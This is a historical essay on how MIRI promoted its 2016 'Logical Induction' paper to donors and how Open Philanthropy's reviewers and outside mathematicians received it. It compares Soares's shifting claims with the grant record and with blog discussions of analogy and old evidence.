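MIRI published "Logical Induction" four days before it opened its only fundraiser of 2016, and it featured the paper prominently in its appeals that autumn. Its claims about the result's importance varied considerably. Soares wrote in September that the work closed a gap in the theory of reasoning. A month later, he told a questioner in a comment thread that "it isn't that big a result".

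### The announcement

Soares did not ask for money in the 12 September announcement. He linked to an abridged version of the paper and a recorded talk, summarised nine properties of logical inductors, and invited corrections because there were "undoubtedly still a number of bugs".

He thought the framework had a good chance of opening new lines of study in decision theory, game theory, metamathematics and the theory of programs that reason about themselves. He was only cautiously optimistic that it would help with counterfactual reasoning and other problems of aligning AI with human values.

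MIRI gave one worked example of such a problem, in a footnote about value learning. Suppose an AI system tries to learn what a person wants by watching them play chess, and the person makes an unforced losing move. The usual approach models people as ideal reasoners who choose whatever best serves their goals, so the system would have to conclude that this person wanted to lose. It should instead be able to conclude that the person failed to see where the move led. Soares suggested that a logical inductor, whose reasoning is also limited, could be used to model the player. This is a sensible use for a theory of limited reasoning, but the paper has no theorem about inferring anyone's goals. A logical inductor can also have any prices on a given day, so the theory does not predict which mistakes a player will make.

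In another footnote, Soares credited Solomonoff induction with inspiring ensemble methods, which combine the predictions of many models and work well in practice. He thought logical induction pointed towards new ensemble methods for logical uncertainty.

The announcement's boldest claim also concerns Solomonoff, whose theory had no counterpart for mathematical statements. Soares wrote that "Logical induction closes this gap." The paper makes a more qualified claim, since Garrabrant and colleagues list five desirable features that their method lacks or may lack.

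The theorems about the algorithm getting ahead of proofs cover infinite sequences of similar statements, not single conjectures, which donors could also easily have missed. Soares described a reasoner waiting for proofs of claims such as the abc conjecture, a well-known problem about whole numbers, and wrote that the algorithm gives provable conjectures high probabilities long before anyone can produce the proofs. A donor might have concluded that the algorithm gives useful information about the abc conjecture itself. Soares did warn that his summary was "quite vague" and sent readers to the paper for exact statements.

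### Two versions of the appeal

In its 16 September appeal, MIRI (2016) began with a long list of the year's news and then named three "major developments" from the previous three weeks. The first was the paper, which it described in one sentence. The second was a $500,000 grant from Open Philanthropy, and the third was the launch of a centre for AI safety research at the University of California, Berkeley, also with Open Philanthropy's support.

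MIRI connected donations to the new logical induction result only when it described its higher fundraising targets. Its basic target was $750,000, and the higher ones were $1 million and $1.25 million. With the higher amounts, it said, it could more confidently pay a larger pool of outside researchers to do early work on logical induction and on a newer agenda concerned with machine learning. MIRI was not raising money for logical induction in particular. It planned to spend about half its research time on the machine learning agenda, and it wanted to grow from seven technical research staff to between 13 and 17.

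On 9 October MIRI told its newsletter readers that a more detailed appeal was now on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. Many of MIRI's donors came from that community. In the longer appeal, Soares put the paper first in the news and linked to discussions of it on two mathematics blogs, *Shtetl-Optimized*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, and *The n-Category Café*, where Yuan had written about it.

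The commenter Gregory objected that the people blogging about the paper were already in MIRI's circle. Soares replied that he did not think MIRI had ever worked with Aaronson, although they were on good terms. Yuan had closer ties to MIRI. He had been an unpaid intern there in 2013, had attended three of its early workshops, and sometimes tutored its staff for pay. The appeal mentioned none of this. Donors who took the links as a sign of outside interest were therefore right about Aaronson's blog but only partly right about Yuan's.

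The longer version was more careful about the grant. In September MIRI had listed the grant right after the paper and added only that renewal was likely, so a reader could have taken it as a verdict on MIRI's research. In October Soares wrote that the grant was "not a full endorsement of MIRI" and that Open Philanthropy disagreed with MIRI's approach on several points, some of which he discussed.

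### "Fully naturalized AIXI"

In the longer appeal, Soares also wrote that he had set MIRI the "very ambitious" benchmark the year before of developing "a fully naturalized AIXI by 2020". He called logical induction "a promising step in that direction".

AIXI is an equation by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter that defines an ideal agent. The agent considers every computable way its world might work, gives simpler possibilities more weight, as Solomonoff induction does, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI. It also assumes that the agent is outside the world it reasons about and larger than that world, which is false for any real machine. A "naturalized" version would be a part of its world, smaller than the whole, and would have to reason about things too big for it to simulate, including itself.

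The phrase came from an earlier question session on the same forum, held when Soares had just become executive director. Asked what advances MIRI hoped to make in five years, Soares (2015) answered in *I am Nate Soares, AMA!* that the most obvious goal was a fully naturalized AIXI. He meant a solid theoretical understanding of how to build a safe general intelligence by brute force, given absurd amounts of computing power. AIXI itself does not provide that understanding. Soares wrote that even with unlimited computing power he would not know how to write a program that reliably turned as much of the universe as possible into diamond. To write it, he would need theories of logical uncertainty and counterfactual reasoning, and solutions to a "whole host of other problems".

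He added that five years was "a pretty wildly optimistic timeline", and that he would be thrilled with "concrete progress in any one of the topic areas" in MIRI's agenda. The benchmark began as an answer to a question about hopes, so it would be unfair to treat it as a promise. But Soares repeated it in an appeal for money, which gave donors a date against which to check MIRI's progress, one of the few such dates in these texts. He also warned them that it was unclear how far logical induction and MIRI's other frameworks could take MIRI towards a general theory of ideal reasoning with limited resources.

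In the same 2015 session, a questioner asked how Soares could tell whether MIRI's work was doing more good than harm. Soares answered that a good formal understanding of logical uncertainty was "quite likely to shorten AI timelines", meaning that advanced AI would arrive sooner. He thought this was worth it because he would rather have ten years and systems with solid foundations than twenty years and systems held together by hacks and late patches. Neither of the 2016 appeals mentioned that the result they advertised might make advanced AI arrive sooner.

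### The question session of October 2016

On 12 October, MIRI staff answered questions in *Ask MIRI Anything (AMA)* (2016), and logical induction headed their list of the year's news. A questioner wanted to know whether MIRI had changed its view of its chances of success. Soares recalled that in 2015 he had named five big open problems:

- reasoning well, in the long run, under logical uncertainty
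- identifying the best available decision, given a model of the world and a set of goals
- learning about an environment from inside it
- working out what an agent's goals refer to in a realistic model of the world
- reasoning about the behaviour of smarter reasoners.

Soares had said he would be thrilled by serious progress on any of the big open problems within five years. Garrabrant then "promptly" developed logical induction, which Soares counted as "serious progress on two (maybe three)" of them.

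He did not say which ones. Logical uncertainty must be one, and reasoning about smarter reasoners is very probably another, because of the self-trust theorem. The "maybe" could refer to learning from inside an environment or to decisions. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a co-author of the paper, told the session that the framework was already producing "preliminary insights into decision theory", such as models of agents that in some cases learn sensible beliefs about their own actions.

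When someone asked how the paper had changed MIRI's strategy, Soares said that the strategy had hardly changed. The result had raised his confidence in MIRI's mathematical intuitions and in its way of attacking large, vague problems, but MIRI had already based its strategy on the assumption that both were good. He added that logical induction was one step on a path, "not a tool for aligning AI systems on the object level", and not very useful in isolation.

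Soares treated the paper mainly as evidence about MIRI. He said that he would have lost confidence in the approach if MIRI had gone five years without a result of this calibre, and that as recently as 2015 this had seemed a real possibility. If so, MIRI could have failed his test, which counts in his favour. But MIRI chose the problems and also judged the calibre of the results. A donor who read only the appeals would not have seen how modest a role Soares gave the paper, because he explained it most plainly in a comment thread.

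Another questioner in *Ask MIRI Anything (AMA)*, which took place during a fundraiser, asked how someone with only college-level mathematics should evaluate MIRI. Rob Bensinger, who managed MIRI's research communications, could offer no simple rule beyond "look for lots of separate lines of indirect evidence". As examples, he said that Aaronson thought logical induction important and theoretically interesting, but that Open Philanthropy's reviewers had found the preliminary results that led to it unimpressive.

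One MIRI respondent predicted how machine learning researchers who already found AIXI useful would judge logical induction after spending a couple of hours on it. The respondent gave a 70% chance that at least 40% of them would think it at least a third as interesting or useful as AIXI. The respondent thought that researchers with no use for Solomonoff induction probably wouldn't find logical induction compelling either.

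### Talks, and MIRI's own assessment

Andrew Critch, another co-author, presented the work in 2016 at EA Global in San Francisco, a conference for effective altruists. He discussed what an ideal method of this kind should achieve and the implications for what a very powerful AI system could learn. On 11 October MIRI posted a more technical talk, along with Critch's summary of the paper as "a financial solution to the computer science problem of metamathematics". Critch also spoke about the paper at Princeton, Harvard and MIT, and Soares spoke about it at an effective altruism conference in Oxford.

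In its review of the year, MIRI (2017) called logical induction "possibly our most significant technical result to date". This is compatible with what Soares had said in October, since an institute's best result can still be small compared with the problem it is working on. MIRI also used the review to compare the progress it had predicted for 2016 with the progress it thought it had made.

| Research area | Predicted for 2016 | Reported |
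|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty and learning from inside an environment | Sizable | Sizable |
| Decision theory | Modest | Modest |
| Reasoning about smarter successors | Limited | Modest to strong |
| Limiting the harm from flawed systems | Modest | Limited |
| Specifying human values | Modest | Weak to modest |

MIRI graded itself, but the grades are useful because it had made the predictions beforehand. Logical induction helped most with reasoning about smarter successors, an area where MIRI had expected little. MIRI had planned to put less work into that area in 2016 because it thought it needed other tools first, but it then found the new framework "surprisingly useful" there. MIRI fell short of its predictions in the two areas that deal most directly with flawed systems and human values. Its examples of work on values did not include the use of logical induction that Soares had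 illustrated with the chess player.

### What the fundraiser brought in

The fundraiser closed on 31 October. By MIRI's later count, it raised $589,248 from 251 donors, about $160,000 short of the basic target. MIRI's *Post-fundraiser update* (2016) warned that if the gap remained, MIRI would need larger reserves before it could expand the team much. Donors made up the difference in November and December.

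It is hard to tell from these totals whether the paper persuaded anyone. Four days before the close, when MIRI had received only about $384,000, Soares worried that donors were expecting Open Philanthropy to provide the money or were reading its grant as a signal to hold back. Gregory suspected that Open Philanthropy's critical review had put people off. MIRI's income for the year rose by 44%, or about $701,000, to $2,285,200. But before it released the paper, MIRI had already announced the Open Philanthropy grant and a $300,000 donation from Blake Borgeson, which together came to $800,000, more than the whole increase.

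The next year's fundraiser did much better. *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update* (2017) reported in late December that donations had passed the third and final target. It also recommended a talk by Soares on AI alignment as an introduction to MIRI's work.

### A success at deconfusion

Soares wrote his November 2018 post on deconfusion partly to recruit software engineers, but donors were also likely to see it. MIRI (2018) published a summary of it on its blog on 26 November, the same day as that year's fundraising appeal, which raised $946,981 from 345 donors.

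Nate Soares argued that MIRI was a good place for this kind of research by listing its past successes, "according to me, at least". The list included logical induction, MIRI's work on decision theory, and its part in getting people to see that AI accidents were a serious risk. He said logical inductors gave "at least a clue" about why people use words like "probably" when they talk about mathematics. He called this "an interesting hint" and not a full answer to how probabilistic reasoning about mathematical facts works, although in 2016 he had written that logical induction closed the gap.

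The post also quotes Anna Salamon, a member of MIRI's board and president of the Center for Applied Rationality. Salamon noted that MIRI had been very excited about logical induction and had gone to paranoid lengths to check that it wasn't dangerous before releasing it, even though it had "only a moderate amount of math and no practical engineering at all". She was defending MIRI, though her remarks read like an attack out of context. She argued that MIRI's efforts would look "mostly inane" to someone without the concept of deconfusion but made good sense to someone who had it.

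In 2016, Soares told donors that MIRI's research could help inspire new AI techniques with a better theoretical basis than existing ones, so that the first generally intelligent machines would be easier to align. Donors could look for techniques that drew on the research. Neither of MIRI's appeals that year used the word "deconfusion", but in 2018 Soares wrote that the point of theories like logical induction was "just deconfusion", which is much harder for a donor to check.

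MIRI called the algorithm theoretical from the first day, and in the October session Soares valued the paper chiefly for what it showed about MIRI's methods. Jessica Taylor, a co-author, told the same session that the ideal MIRI researcher takes a thorny philosophical problem and breaks off parts of it to formalise, which is close to what Soares later meant by deconfusion. It would therefore be too harsh to conclude that MIRI lowered its aims when no techniques appeared. Still, a donor who gave in 2016 because of the paper could reasonably have expected it to influence how people build AI, and MIRI did not tell donors until two years later that the paper was not meant for machine learning researchers to use.

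## How much did the result count with funders?

Open Philanthropy made four general support grants to MIRI between 2016 and 2020, worth about $14.6 million altogether. It named logical induction as a main reason for only one of them, the $3.75 million grant of October 2017. It was still sceptical of MIRI's research when it made that grant, and it did not mention the paper when it gave about twice as much in 2020.

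| Year | Amount | Length | Logical induction in the stated reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | 1 year | A possible sign of improvement, not yet written up |
| 2017 | $3,750,000 | 3 years | A main reason |
| 2019 | $2,652,500 | 2 years | Not mentioned |
| 2020 | $7,703,750 | 2 years | Not mentioned |

### The 2016 review

In 2016 Open Philanthropy examined five results: a paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar on theorem-proving software, an unfinished draft by Vadim Kosoy on "optimal predictors", the two April papers on logical uncertainty, and logical induction. Two of the funder's four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) read each of the four written items. Seven of the outside reviewers were computer science professors and one was a graduate student. Dewey and Christiano reviewed logical induction based on a presentation.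 Programme staff and the advisers then spent a day discussing their findings.

They wanted to know whether solving the problems on MIRI's agenda would make advanced AI safer, and how much progress MIRI had made on them. The advisers generally did not think solving the problems would be crucial, though some thought it could help but would be hard. The advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, led to transformative AI within 20 years.

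The reviewers mostly found the progress technically nontrivial but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what "an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student" might produce in one to three years. Its advisers thought the word "unsupervised" was important because a supervised student would get substantially more done.

Open Philanthropy did not explain how much the two reviews of logical induction affected this verdict. It noted that MIRI considered the result more impressive than its older work, but said it would remain very uncertain about this until MIRI had written the result up.

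Fallenstein and Kumar's paper was the exception to the lukewarm verdict. They had built software in which a program can check proofs about another proof-checking program, and so on to any chosen depth. The outside reviewer in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) estimated that only about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. One of the funder's advisers thought it looked like the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but rated it "less promising than usual" as safety research because they expected real AI systems to rely on rules of thumb, not proofs. Someone who admired the mathematics of logical induction could easily have similar doubts about its value as safety research.

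### Objections that also apply to logical induction

The published reviews cover only the three finished papers, but at least two criticisms of *Inductive Coherence* also apply to its successor, *Logical Induction*. One adviser objected that *Inductive Coherence* guaranteed only what a system would eventually do, so a system could be certain of something it had not proved as long as it would correct itself given more computing time. The adviser wanted to know whether a fixed system was behaving reasonably now. An outside reviewer suspected that no program could determine how close an early probability was to its final value.

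In MIRI's favour, the adviser thought the conflict between its two notions of good reasoning was perhaps more interesting than the paper and might lead to something more exciting.

An outside reviewer of the other April paper, however, did not believe that its methods would lead to significant future work. In announcing the grant, MIRI (2016) called the reviews "generally negative" but replied that the two papers had led directly to a more significant result, logical induction. This is a good answer to the charge that the line of research was mathematically unproductive, but not to the advisers who doubted that it would make AI safer.

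### Soares's forecasts

Before the reviews began, Nick Beckstead, the programme officer who led the investigation, asked Soares to predict them. Soares gave these probabilities for the outside reviewers' ratings and warned that he hadn't thought very hard about them.

| Work | Good | Meh | Bad | Actual reception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | 60% | 20% | Neither outside reviewer was impressed |
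| *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* | 8% | 57% | 35% | Both outside reviewers were critical |
| Kosoy's draft | 25% | 35% | 40% | Very mixed |
| Fallenstein and Kumar's paper | 10% | 65% | 25% | The one outside reviewer was impressed |

He also predicted how the funder's advisers would rate the work. He gave *Inductive Coherence* a 45% chance of being rated "good" as progress on MIRI's agenda, but only a 20% chance of being rated "good" as progress on AI risk, where he thought "bad" was the most likely rating, at 45%. For Fallenstein and Kumar's paper, the chances of a "good" rating were 50% and 15%, respectively. He evidently expected the advisers to agree that MIRI was making progress on its agenda but doubt that the progress mattered for AI risk. The published email contains no forecast for logical induction.

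Soares had given Fallenstein and Kumar's paper a one in ten chance of a warm reception, and it received one. He had written that he would be quite surprised if reviewers found serious technical flaws. But one outside reviewer of the paper on delays found several problems in the proof of its main theorem and concluded that the results could not be established as written, though the reviewer suspected that considerable effort would fix the problems. Soares conceded that the proof was "a bit lax", and Jessica Taylor posted clarifications.

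The two reviewers of that paper also thought its results easy to obtain. One estimated that a junior professor or postdoctoral researcher could reproduce them in a couple of weeks, and the other thought a competent graduate student could do so in a day or two. Soares did not really dispute this. In the comments on MIRI's longer appeal, he said that the proof had taken less than a week. He was impressed instead that Scott Garrabrant had noticed the conflict between the two methods.

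Soares said he had offered that conflict to Open Philanthropy as a single result, but it sent the two April papers to reviewers separately. He had meant to warn its staff that the papers gave little evidence about MIRI's technical ability, but he believed they had taken the warning to apply only to the outside reviews. He had also submitted a game theory paper that he thought outsiders would like better, with at least a 40% chance of a "good" rating, but Open Philanthropy left it out because it did not meet other criteria. The review therefore probably underrated MIRI's ability, but a better choice of papers would not have changed the advisers' view that the agenda had little to do with the AI systems they expected.

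### Why the first grant was $500,000

Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more full-time researchers, but decided against it mainly because it had doubts about the research. It still gave $500,000, mostly for reasons other than the research. MIRI had been early to describe the problem of aligning AI with human values, it was one of few organisations ready to spend money on the subject, and its unusual pessimism added to the variety of views in the field. MIRI's senior staff had also put a lot of time into the review, and Open Philanthropy wanted to compensate them for it. Finally, Open Philanthropy thought its own technical assessment might be wrong.

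The funder thought it could make a case for any figure between nothing and $1.5 million a year. It chose the one it felt would "most accurately signal our attitude toward MIRI". The size of the grant was therefore partly a message to other people, which matters for interpreting the increase a year later.

Open Philanthropy saw a strong chance of renewing the grant after one year. It planned a more thorough reassessment after two years, when it would probably want a stronger and more easily judged case for the relevance of the agent foundations work, impressive results from MIRI's newer machine learning agenda, or some other new benefit.

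### Advice to donors in late 2016

By the end of 2016, about three months after the paper became public, several people with some knowledge of MIRI had recommended MIRI to donors. In a December update to its appeal, MIRI linked to recommendations by Dewey, Beckstead and Owen Cotton-Barratt, among others, as outside endorsements. None of these three gave logical induction as a reason for recommending MIRI.

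Dewey's omission is the most interesting, because he had reviewed the result himself. In Open Philanthropy's published suggestions for individual donors, he quoted five points in MIRI's favour from the grant write-up, in his own order of importance. He put MIRI's readiness to use more money first and its contribution to intellectual diversity second. The fifth was that MIRI's research might improve, particularly because some of its staff had turned to machine learning. He also praised MIRI's focus on catastrophic risks and on doing whatever it thought most effective, although he disagreed with its judgement about what that was. The write-up predated the paper's release, so he may not have revisited the question. But if he had thought that logical induction greatly strengthened the case for MIRI, this was an obvious place to mention it. He explained his doubts about the research at more length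 in a 2017 essay.

Beckstead preferred MIRI to his former employer, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, because he saw a larger funding gap at MIRI. The funder cautioned readers not to take any of these suggestions as outright recommendations. Dewey added that he would not treat Open Philanthropy's funding of MIRI as decisive evidence.

In *Why I'm donating to MIRI this year*, Cotton-Barratt (2016) explained why he was giving to MIRI for the first time. His opinion of its approach had hardly changed, but money was now arriving quickly in the rest of the field, and other groups were building links with mainstream AI research. He thought those groups were short of talented people, while MIRI had people it could hire and had just missed its fundraising target, so he expected an extra donation to do more at MIRI. His argument did not depend on the logical induction result.

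He did defend MIRI's technical record. He knew many doctoral students in mathematics at Oxford, and found the comparison with an unsupervised student "bemusingly unfair" unless it meant some of the most talented of them. He thought much of MIRI's contribution was stating problems precisely for the first time, after which the solutions were sometimes easy. He gave MIRI's work on the foundations of game theory as an example.

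Cotton-Barratt also partly answered the commenter Gregory, who suspected that MIRI's research was weak. People at MIRI had sometimes failed repeatedly to explain an idea to Cotton-Barratt, then succeeded more than a year later. For example, he had once thought decision theory pretty irrelevant to AI safety, but now saw how it could matter. He took this as evidence that MIRI's researchers sometimes had sound intuitions they could not yet communicate. But he also thought that natural and correct ideas tend to be easier to explain, so each failed explanation made him a little less confident in the idea.

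Anna Salamon, of MIRI's board, argued in the comments that AI safety was still at a stage where there was no general agreement about anyone's work. At that stage, she argued, good research may take years to become clear to outsiders, and researchers who have to satisfy funders may choose problems that are easy to explain over ones that matter. She wanted researchers to have secure funding and follow their own judgement. Cotton-Barratt accepted much of this, but suspected that MIRI put far too little effort into explaining its foundations. If Salamon was right, a funder at that stage has to rely on its judgement of the researchers, and should not change its mind much because of referees' reports, whether bad ones about the April papers or a good one about logical induction.

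### The 2017 grant

Open Philanthropy partly changed its mind, and sooner than it had planned. Its October 2017 grant was $1.25 million a year, two and a half times the previous rate and close to the $1.5 million it had rejected in 2016.

Open Philanthropy gave two main reasons. The first was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher who was interested in AI safety and was rated as outstanding by at least one of the funder's close advisers and by the machine learning community generally. The funder had not previously found anyone who fit this description comparably well and was comparably excited about MIRI's technical work. The second reason was that it had by then made several more grants in AI safety, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like an outsized endorsement of MIRI's approach.

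It also said that it would not generally offer a lab a comparable grant because of such a review alone. It considered this review significant only together with the original case for MIRI, which included MIRI's thoughtfulness about AI risk, its distinctive views and its history in the field. It wrote that the balance of its advisers' opinions and arguments "still leaves us skeptical of the value of MIRI's research". But it thought there was now a much more robust case that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable", given how different it was from other work on AI safety.

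These statements are consistent. A funder that hopes for a few very large successes may support research that will probably fail, as long as it has a real chance of being very valuable. One excellent researcher's enthusiasm makes it harder to believe that no competent person outside MIRI's circle could see value in the work, though it does not show that most experts are wrong.

The review was still only one opinion, and Open Philanthropy did not say how many other researchers it had consulted about the paper. The number matters because a funder that keeps looking for a distinguished researcher who likes MIRI's work may well find one, even if most would be unmoved. Open Philanthropy also did not name the reviewer, and the grant page does not link to the review, whereas in 2016 it had published most of the reviews of the finished papers with the names removed. Other donors therefore could not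 tell whether the reviewer mainly admired the mathematics or also expected it to make AI safer. Open Philanthropy introduced the review by recalling its earlier difficulty in judging MIRI's technical quality, which suggests that the review at least partly addressed that quality.

It is unclear how much of the $3.75 million the paper brought in. The funder was already likely to renew its support at $500,000 for the first year, so the review and the reduced worry about endorsement together explain the extra $750,000 that year. Nobody outside the funder can tell how much each contributed, but the worry about endorsement had eased because of grants to other organisations, not MIRI's results. The review may have mattered more for later years, because in 2016 the funder thought it was unlikely to keep renewing its support for more than two or three years without a stronger case for the research.

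Open Philanthropy based the size of the grant on MIRI's budget. According to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017), $1.25 million a year was half of a conservative estimate of what MIRI could usefully spend annually from 2018 to 2020. Open Philanthropy usually avoided paying more than half of an organisation's costs, and it made the increase conditional on MIRI's ability to raise the rest from others. Donors who gave to MIRI in 2016 and 2017 therefore helped it qualify for the larger grant, whatever they thought of the paper.

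MIRI told its readers that Open Philanthropy had "updated favorably about our technical output". This was slightly more positive than what Open Philanthropy had written, but the full announcement was fair because it also quoted the whole passage about the review, including Open Philanthropy's continuing scepticism and its remark that such a review would not normally justify a grant of this size.

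### A bet on the next review

A year earlier, in October 2016, Gregory had bet Carl Shulman $1,000 at even odds about Open Philanthropy's next review of MIRI. Shulman, who has also served Open Philanthropy as an outside investigator recommending grants, would win if the review rated MIRI's research more favourably than the 2016 one had. The loser would give the money to a charity of the winner's choice.

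Gregory lost, and reported the outcome in the same thread. Shulman chose MIRI as the charity. Gregory took some comfort in thinking that MIRI must be doing better on an important problem than he had supposed.

The bet is a useful record because Shulman and Gregory agreed on the terms in advance, and Gregory, a public critic, then conceded that he had been too pessimistic. But to win, Shulman needed only a review that was more favourable than the earlier, very critical one. Although the 2017 write-up was clearly more favourable, it was only a few paragraphs long and came before the thorough reassessment that Open Philanthropy had planned for 2018. Gregory could lose the bet and still be right that the case for MIRI's research was weak, which is roughly what Open Philanthropy's advisers continued to think.

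### The grants of 2019 and 2020

In February 2019, Open Philanthropy added to its support for MIRI with a grant that MIRI (2019) announced as $2,112,500 over two years. Open Philanthropy raised it to $2,652,500 that November. Its grant page, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019), does not mention logical induction. Open Philanthropy wrote there that it saw the basic pros and cons much as it had in past write-ups, and that a committee had set the amount.

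Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* describes how a small group of staff and trusted outside advisers read material from several organisations, discussed it, and voted separately on how to divide a fixed budget among those organisations. Open Philanthropy then averaged the votes. It adopted this system partly because it had trouble understanding each organisation's strengths and weaknesses well enough to oversee it properly.

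The past write-ups include the one from 2017, so the favourable review may have influenced some members of the committee. But an average of several people's votes doesn't reflect a single reason, and the members also had to consider how much money each organisation could use and what the others would do with it. The funder warned that individual donors sometimes thought it had investigated these organisations more deeply than it had. That is a good reason not to treat the size of the later grants as a measure of what experts thought of MIRI's mathematics.

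In 2020 Open Philanthropy used the same procedure and almost the same wording for its largest grant to MIRI, $7,703,750 over two years. According to MIRI (2020), about $1.46 million of this came through a partnership with Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX. Including the remainder of the 2019 grant, Open Philanthropy's support came to $4.38 million a year, roughly 60% of MIRI's predicted budgets for 2020 and 2021.

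By then, MIRI had been keeping most of its new results private for more than a year. The funder did not say whether the committee had seen any of them. The funder's support grew most when outsiders had little new MIRI research to judge, so the later grants are poor evidence that published theorems persuaded it.

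## How did outside mathematicians and computer scientists receive it?

Academics discussed logical induction on two well-read blogs in autumn 2016, and a specialist conference published a short version of the paper the next year. Most who commented were interested, and a few were enthusiastic. Hardly any wrote as though they had worked through the proofs, and the full paper had no journal version nine years later.

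### An introduction for mathematicians

Yuan wrote his September 2016 post on *The n-Category Café* for readers who already use probability informally. A mathematician who knows only the size of a large number N will guess that it has about a 1/ln N chance of being prime, or roughly 1 in 230 for a hundred-digit number. Mathematicians also expect a tenth of the digits of π to be 7s, although nobody had proved it. Yuan wanted to know what makes probabilities like these reasonable, given that nothing random is going on.

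He began with one answer, coherent probabilities, which fails because it leaves no room for doubt about a digit of π. A coherent set of probabilities amounts to a probability distribution over all the mathematical structures in which the axioms hold. Someone with such probabilities can be unsure which structure is the real one, but every theorem is true in all of them, so this person is certain of every theorem from the start, including those that give the digits of π.

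Yuan was "excited about this circle of ideas" and hoped more mathematicians would take them up. Speaking "very speculatively", he thought logical induction might explain the role of informal probabilistic arguments for difficult conjectures. His example was an argument by Boklan and Conway that there are no Fermat primes (primes of the form 2^(2^n) + 1) beyond the known ones, which are those for n = 0 to 4. A crude version of such an argument again uses 1/ln N as the chance that a number N is prime. The chance for the nth Fermat number is then about 1.44/2^n, and the chances for all n from 5 upwards add up to only about 0.09.

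Logical induction does not yet do what Yuan hoped. Its theorems concern long sequences of similar claims and don't determine how much a figure like 0.09 should count as evidence for a single conjecture.

### Can a logical inductor learn from analogies?

David Corfield, a philosopher of mathematics, raised the most interesting objection in the comments. He had written a book chapter on degrees of belief in mathematics, starting from George Pólya's account of how mathematicians judge what is plausible. Corfield thought analogy was the most important of Pólya's patterns of reasoning. If A resembles B, and A turns out to be true, then B becomes more likely, because some unknown common ground may explain both.

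His historical example was Leonhard Euler's sum of 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 and so on. A polynomial that equals 1 at zero is a product of factors (1 − x/r), one for each root r. Euler treated (sin x)/x as if it were such a polynomial, although it has infinitely many roots, at π, −π, 2π, −2π and so on. This gives

(sin x)/x = (1 − x²/π²)(1 − x²/4π²)(1 − x²/9π²)…

The ordinary series for (sin x)/x begins 1 − x²/6. Comparing the x² terms gives 1/π² + 1/4π² + 1/9π² + … = 1/6, so the sum Euler wanted is π²/6. Karl Weierstrass's factorisation theorem later justified the step, in terms unavailable to Euler. Corfield wanted to know why Euler's hunch was reasonable.

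He also quoted the mathematician John Morgan on the Poincaré conjecture. Experts had no settled view of it until William Thurston made it part of a much broader conjecture. Evidence for the broader conjecture then convinced them that the Poincaré conjecture was true, although none of that evidence bore on it directly.

Corfield thought the source of a mathematician's reasoned belief in a conjecture was "one of the most interesting aspects of this field". He concluded that readers should expect to learn very little about it from the paper, given its stated limitation that a logical inductor cannot direct its effort towards a chosen question.

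The mathematician Mike Shulman did not see the connection, since being unable to direct one's search is different from being unable to form good beliefs. If the limitation turned out to be fundamental, he wrote, it would suggest that nobody can tell in advance which mathematical statements bear on each other. That would be interesting, given how often distant fields of mathematics turn out to overlap. However, Garrabrant and colleagues claimed only that their algorithm has the limitation, not that it is fundamental. Shulman then asked whether the algorithm could detect analogies, adding that he had read nothing about how it worked.

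Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who co-wrote the paper, replied that in a certain sense a logical inductor detects any analogy that a program can detect in polynomial time. Suppose an efficient program lists statements φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on about one kind of object and ψ₁, ψ₂, ψ₃ and so on about another, where φₙ and ψₙ are hard to decide but are usually both true or both false. Then the price of φₙ on day n will approach the price of ψₙ, except where the inductor has found a better way to predict φₙ.

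Mike Shulman found this interesting "at least philosophically", but doubted that many real analogies take the form of two lists that match item by item. Benson-Tilsen agreed. It is hard to see what lists would capture Euler's treatment of (sin x)/x.

Benson-Tilsen then gave a more general argument. Suppose human mathematicians have a mental procedure for making creative leaps that repeatedly turn out to be right. An efficient program could presumably use the same procedure to place bets. That program would be one of the traders, so the inductor's prices would have to become at least as accurate as the mathematicians' judgements.

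The argument is sound if one grants the "presumably", but it doesn't answer Corfield. It implies that a logical inductor would eventually match a good judge of analogies, whatever the judge's method, but it doesn't explain what good judgement is. It also requires a procedure that makes many predictions and learns whether each was right, and the experts' change of mind about the Poincaré conjecture was a single event.

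Yuan suggested that how people actually use analogy was probably a question for cognitive science, while the paper was about how an ideal mathematician with limited computing power ought to reason. That describes the paper fairly, but Corfield had asked about *reasoned* belief, so his question was also about what people ought to conclude from an analogy. No theorem in the paper is specifically about that.

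### A formula for a cone

Corfield's discussion of the problem of old evidence, which Garrabrant and colleagues had left open, was more helpful to MIRI's case. He imagined someone who has worked out a formula for the curved surface area of a cone with its top cut off. The formula gives the right answer for a cylinder, and the person is now 50% sure that it is correct. A friend points out that the formula also gives the right area for a flat ring if the height is set to zero.

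The person already knew the area of a ring. What they have learned is that their formula agrees with it. Suppose they had thought there was a 10% chance that the formula was wrong and would still pass this test. Then the probability that the formula is right becomes

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1) ≈ 83%.

Yuan and Mike Shulman traced the usual difficulty with old evidence to logical omniscience. A logically omniscient person would have known at once that the formula passed, and so could have learned nothing from the friend. The example therefore shows that a purely mathematical discovery can justify changing one's mind by a definite amount, but not that logical induction gives the right amount.

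### Tao and Baez

Terence Tao, who won a Fields Medal in 2006, also commented but gave no opinion of the paper. He pointed readers to a proposal by the computer scientist Boaz Barak for a "Bayesian" version of complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. Barak wanted to model logical uncertainty with "pseudo-distributions", which serve as probabilities for an observer with limited computing power. Tao regretted that the idea did not yet have much of a rigorous framework. Logical induction did have exact definitions and an existence proof.

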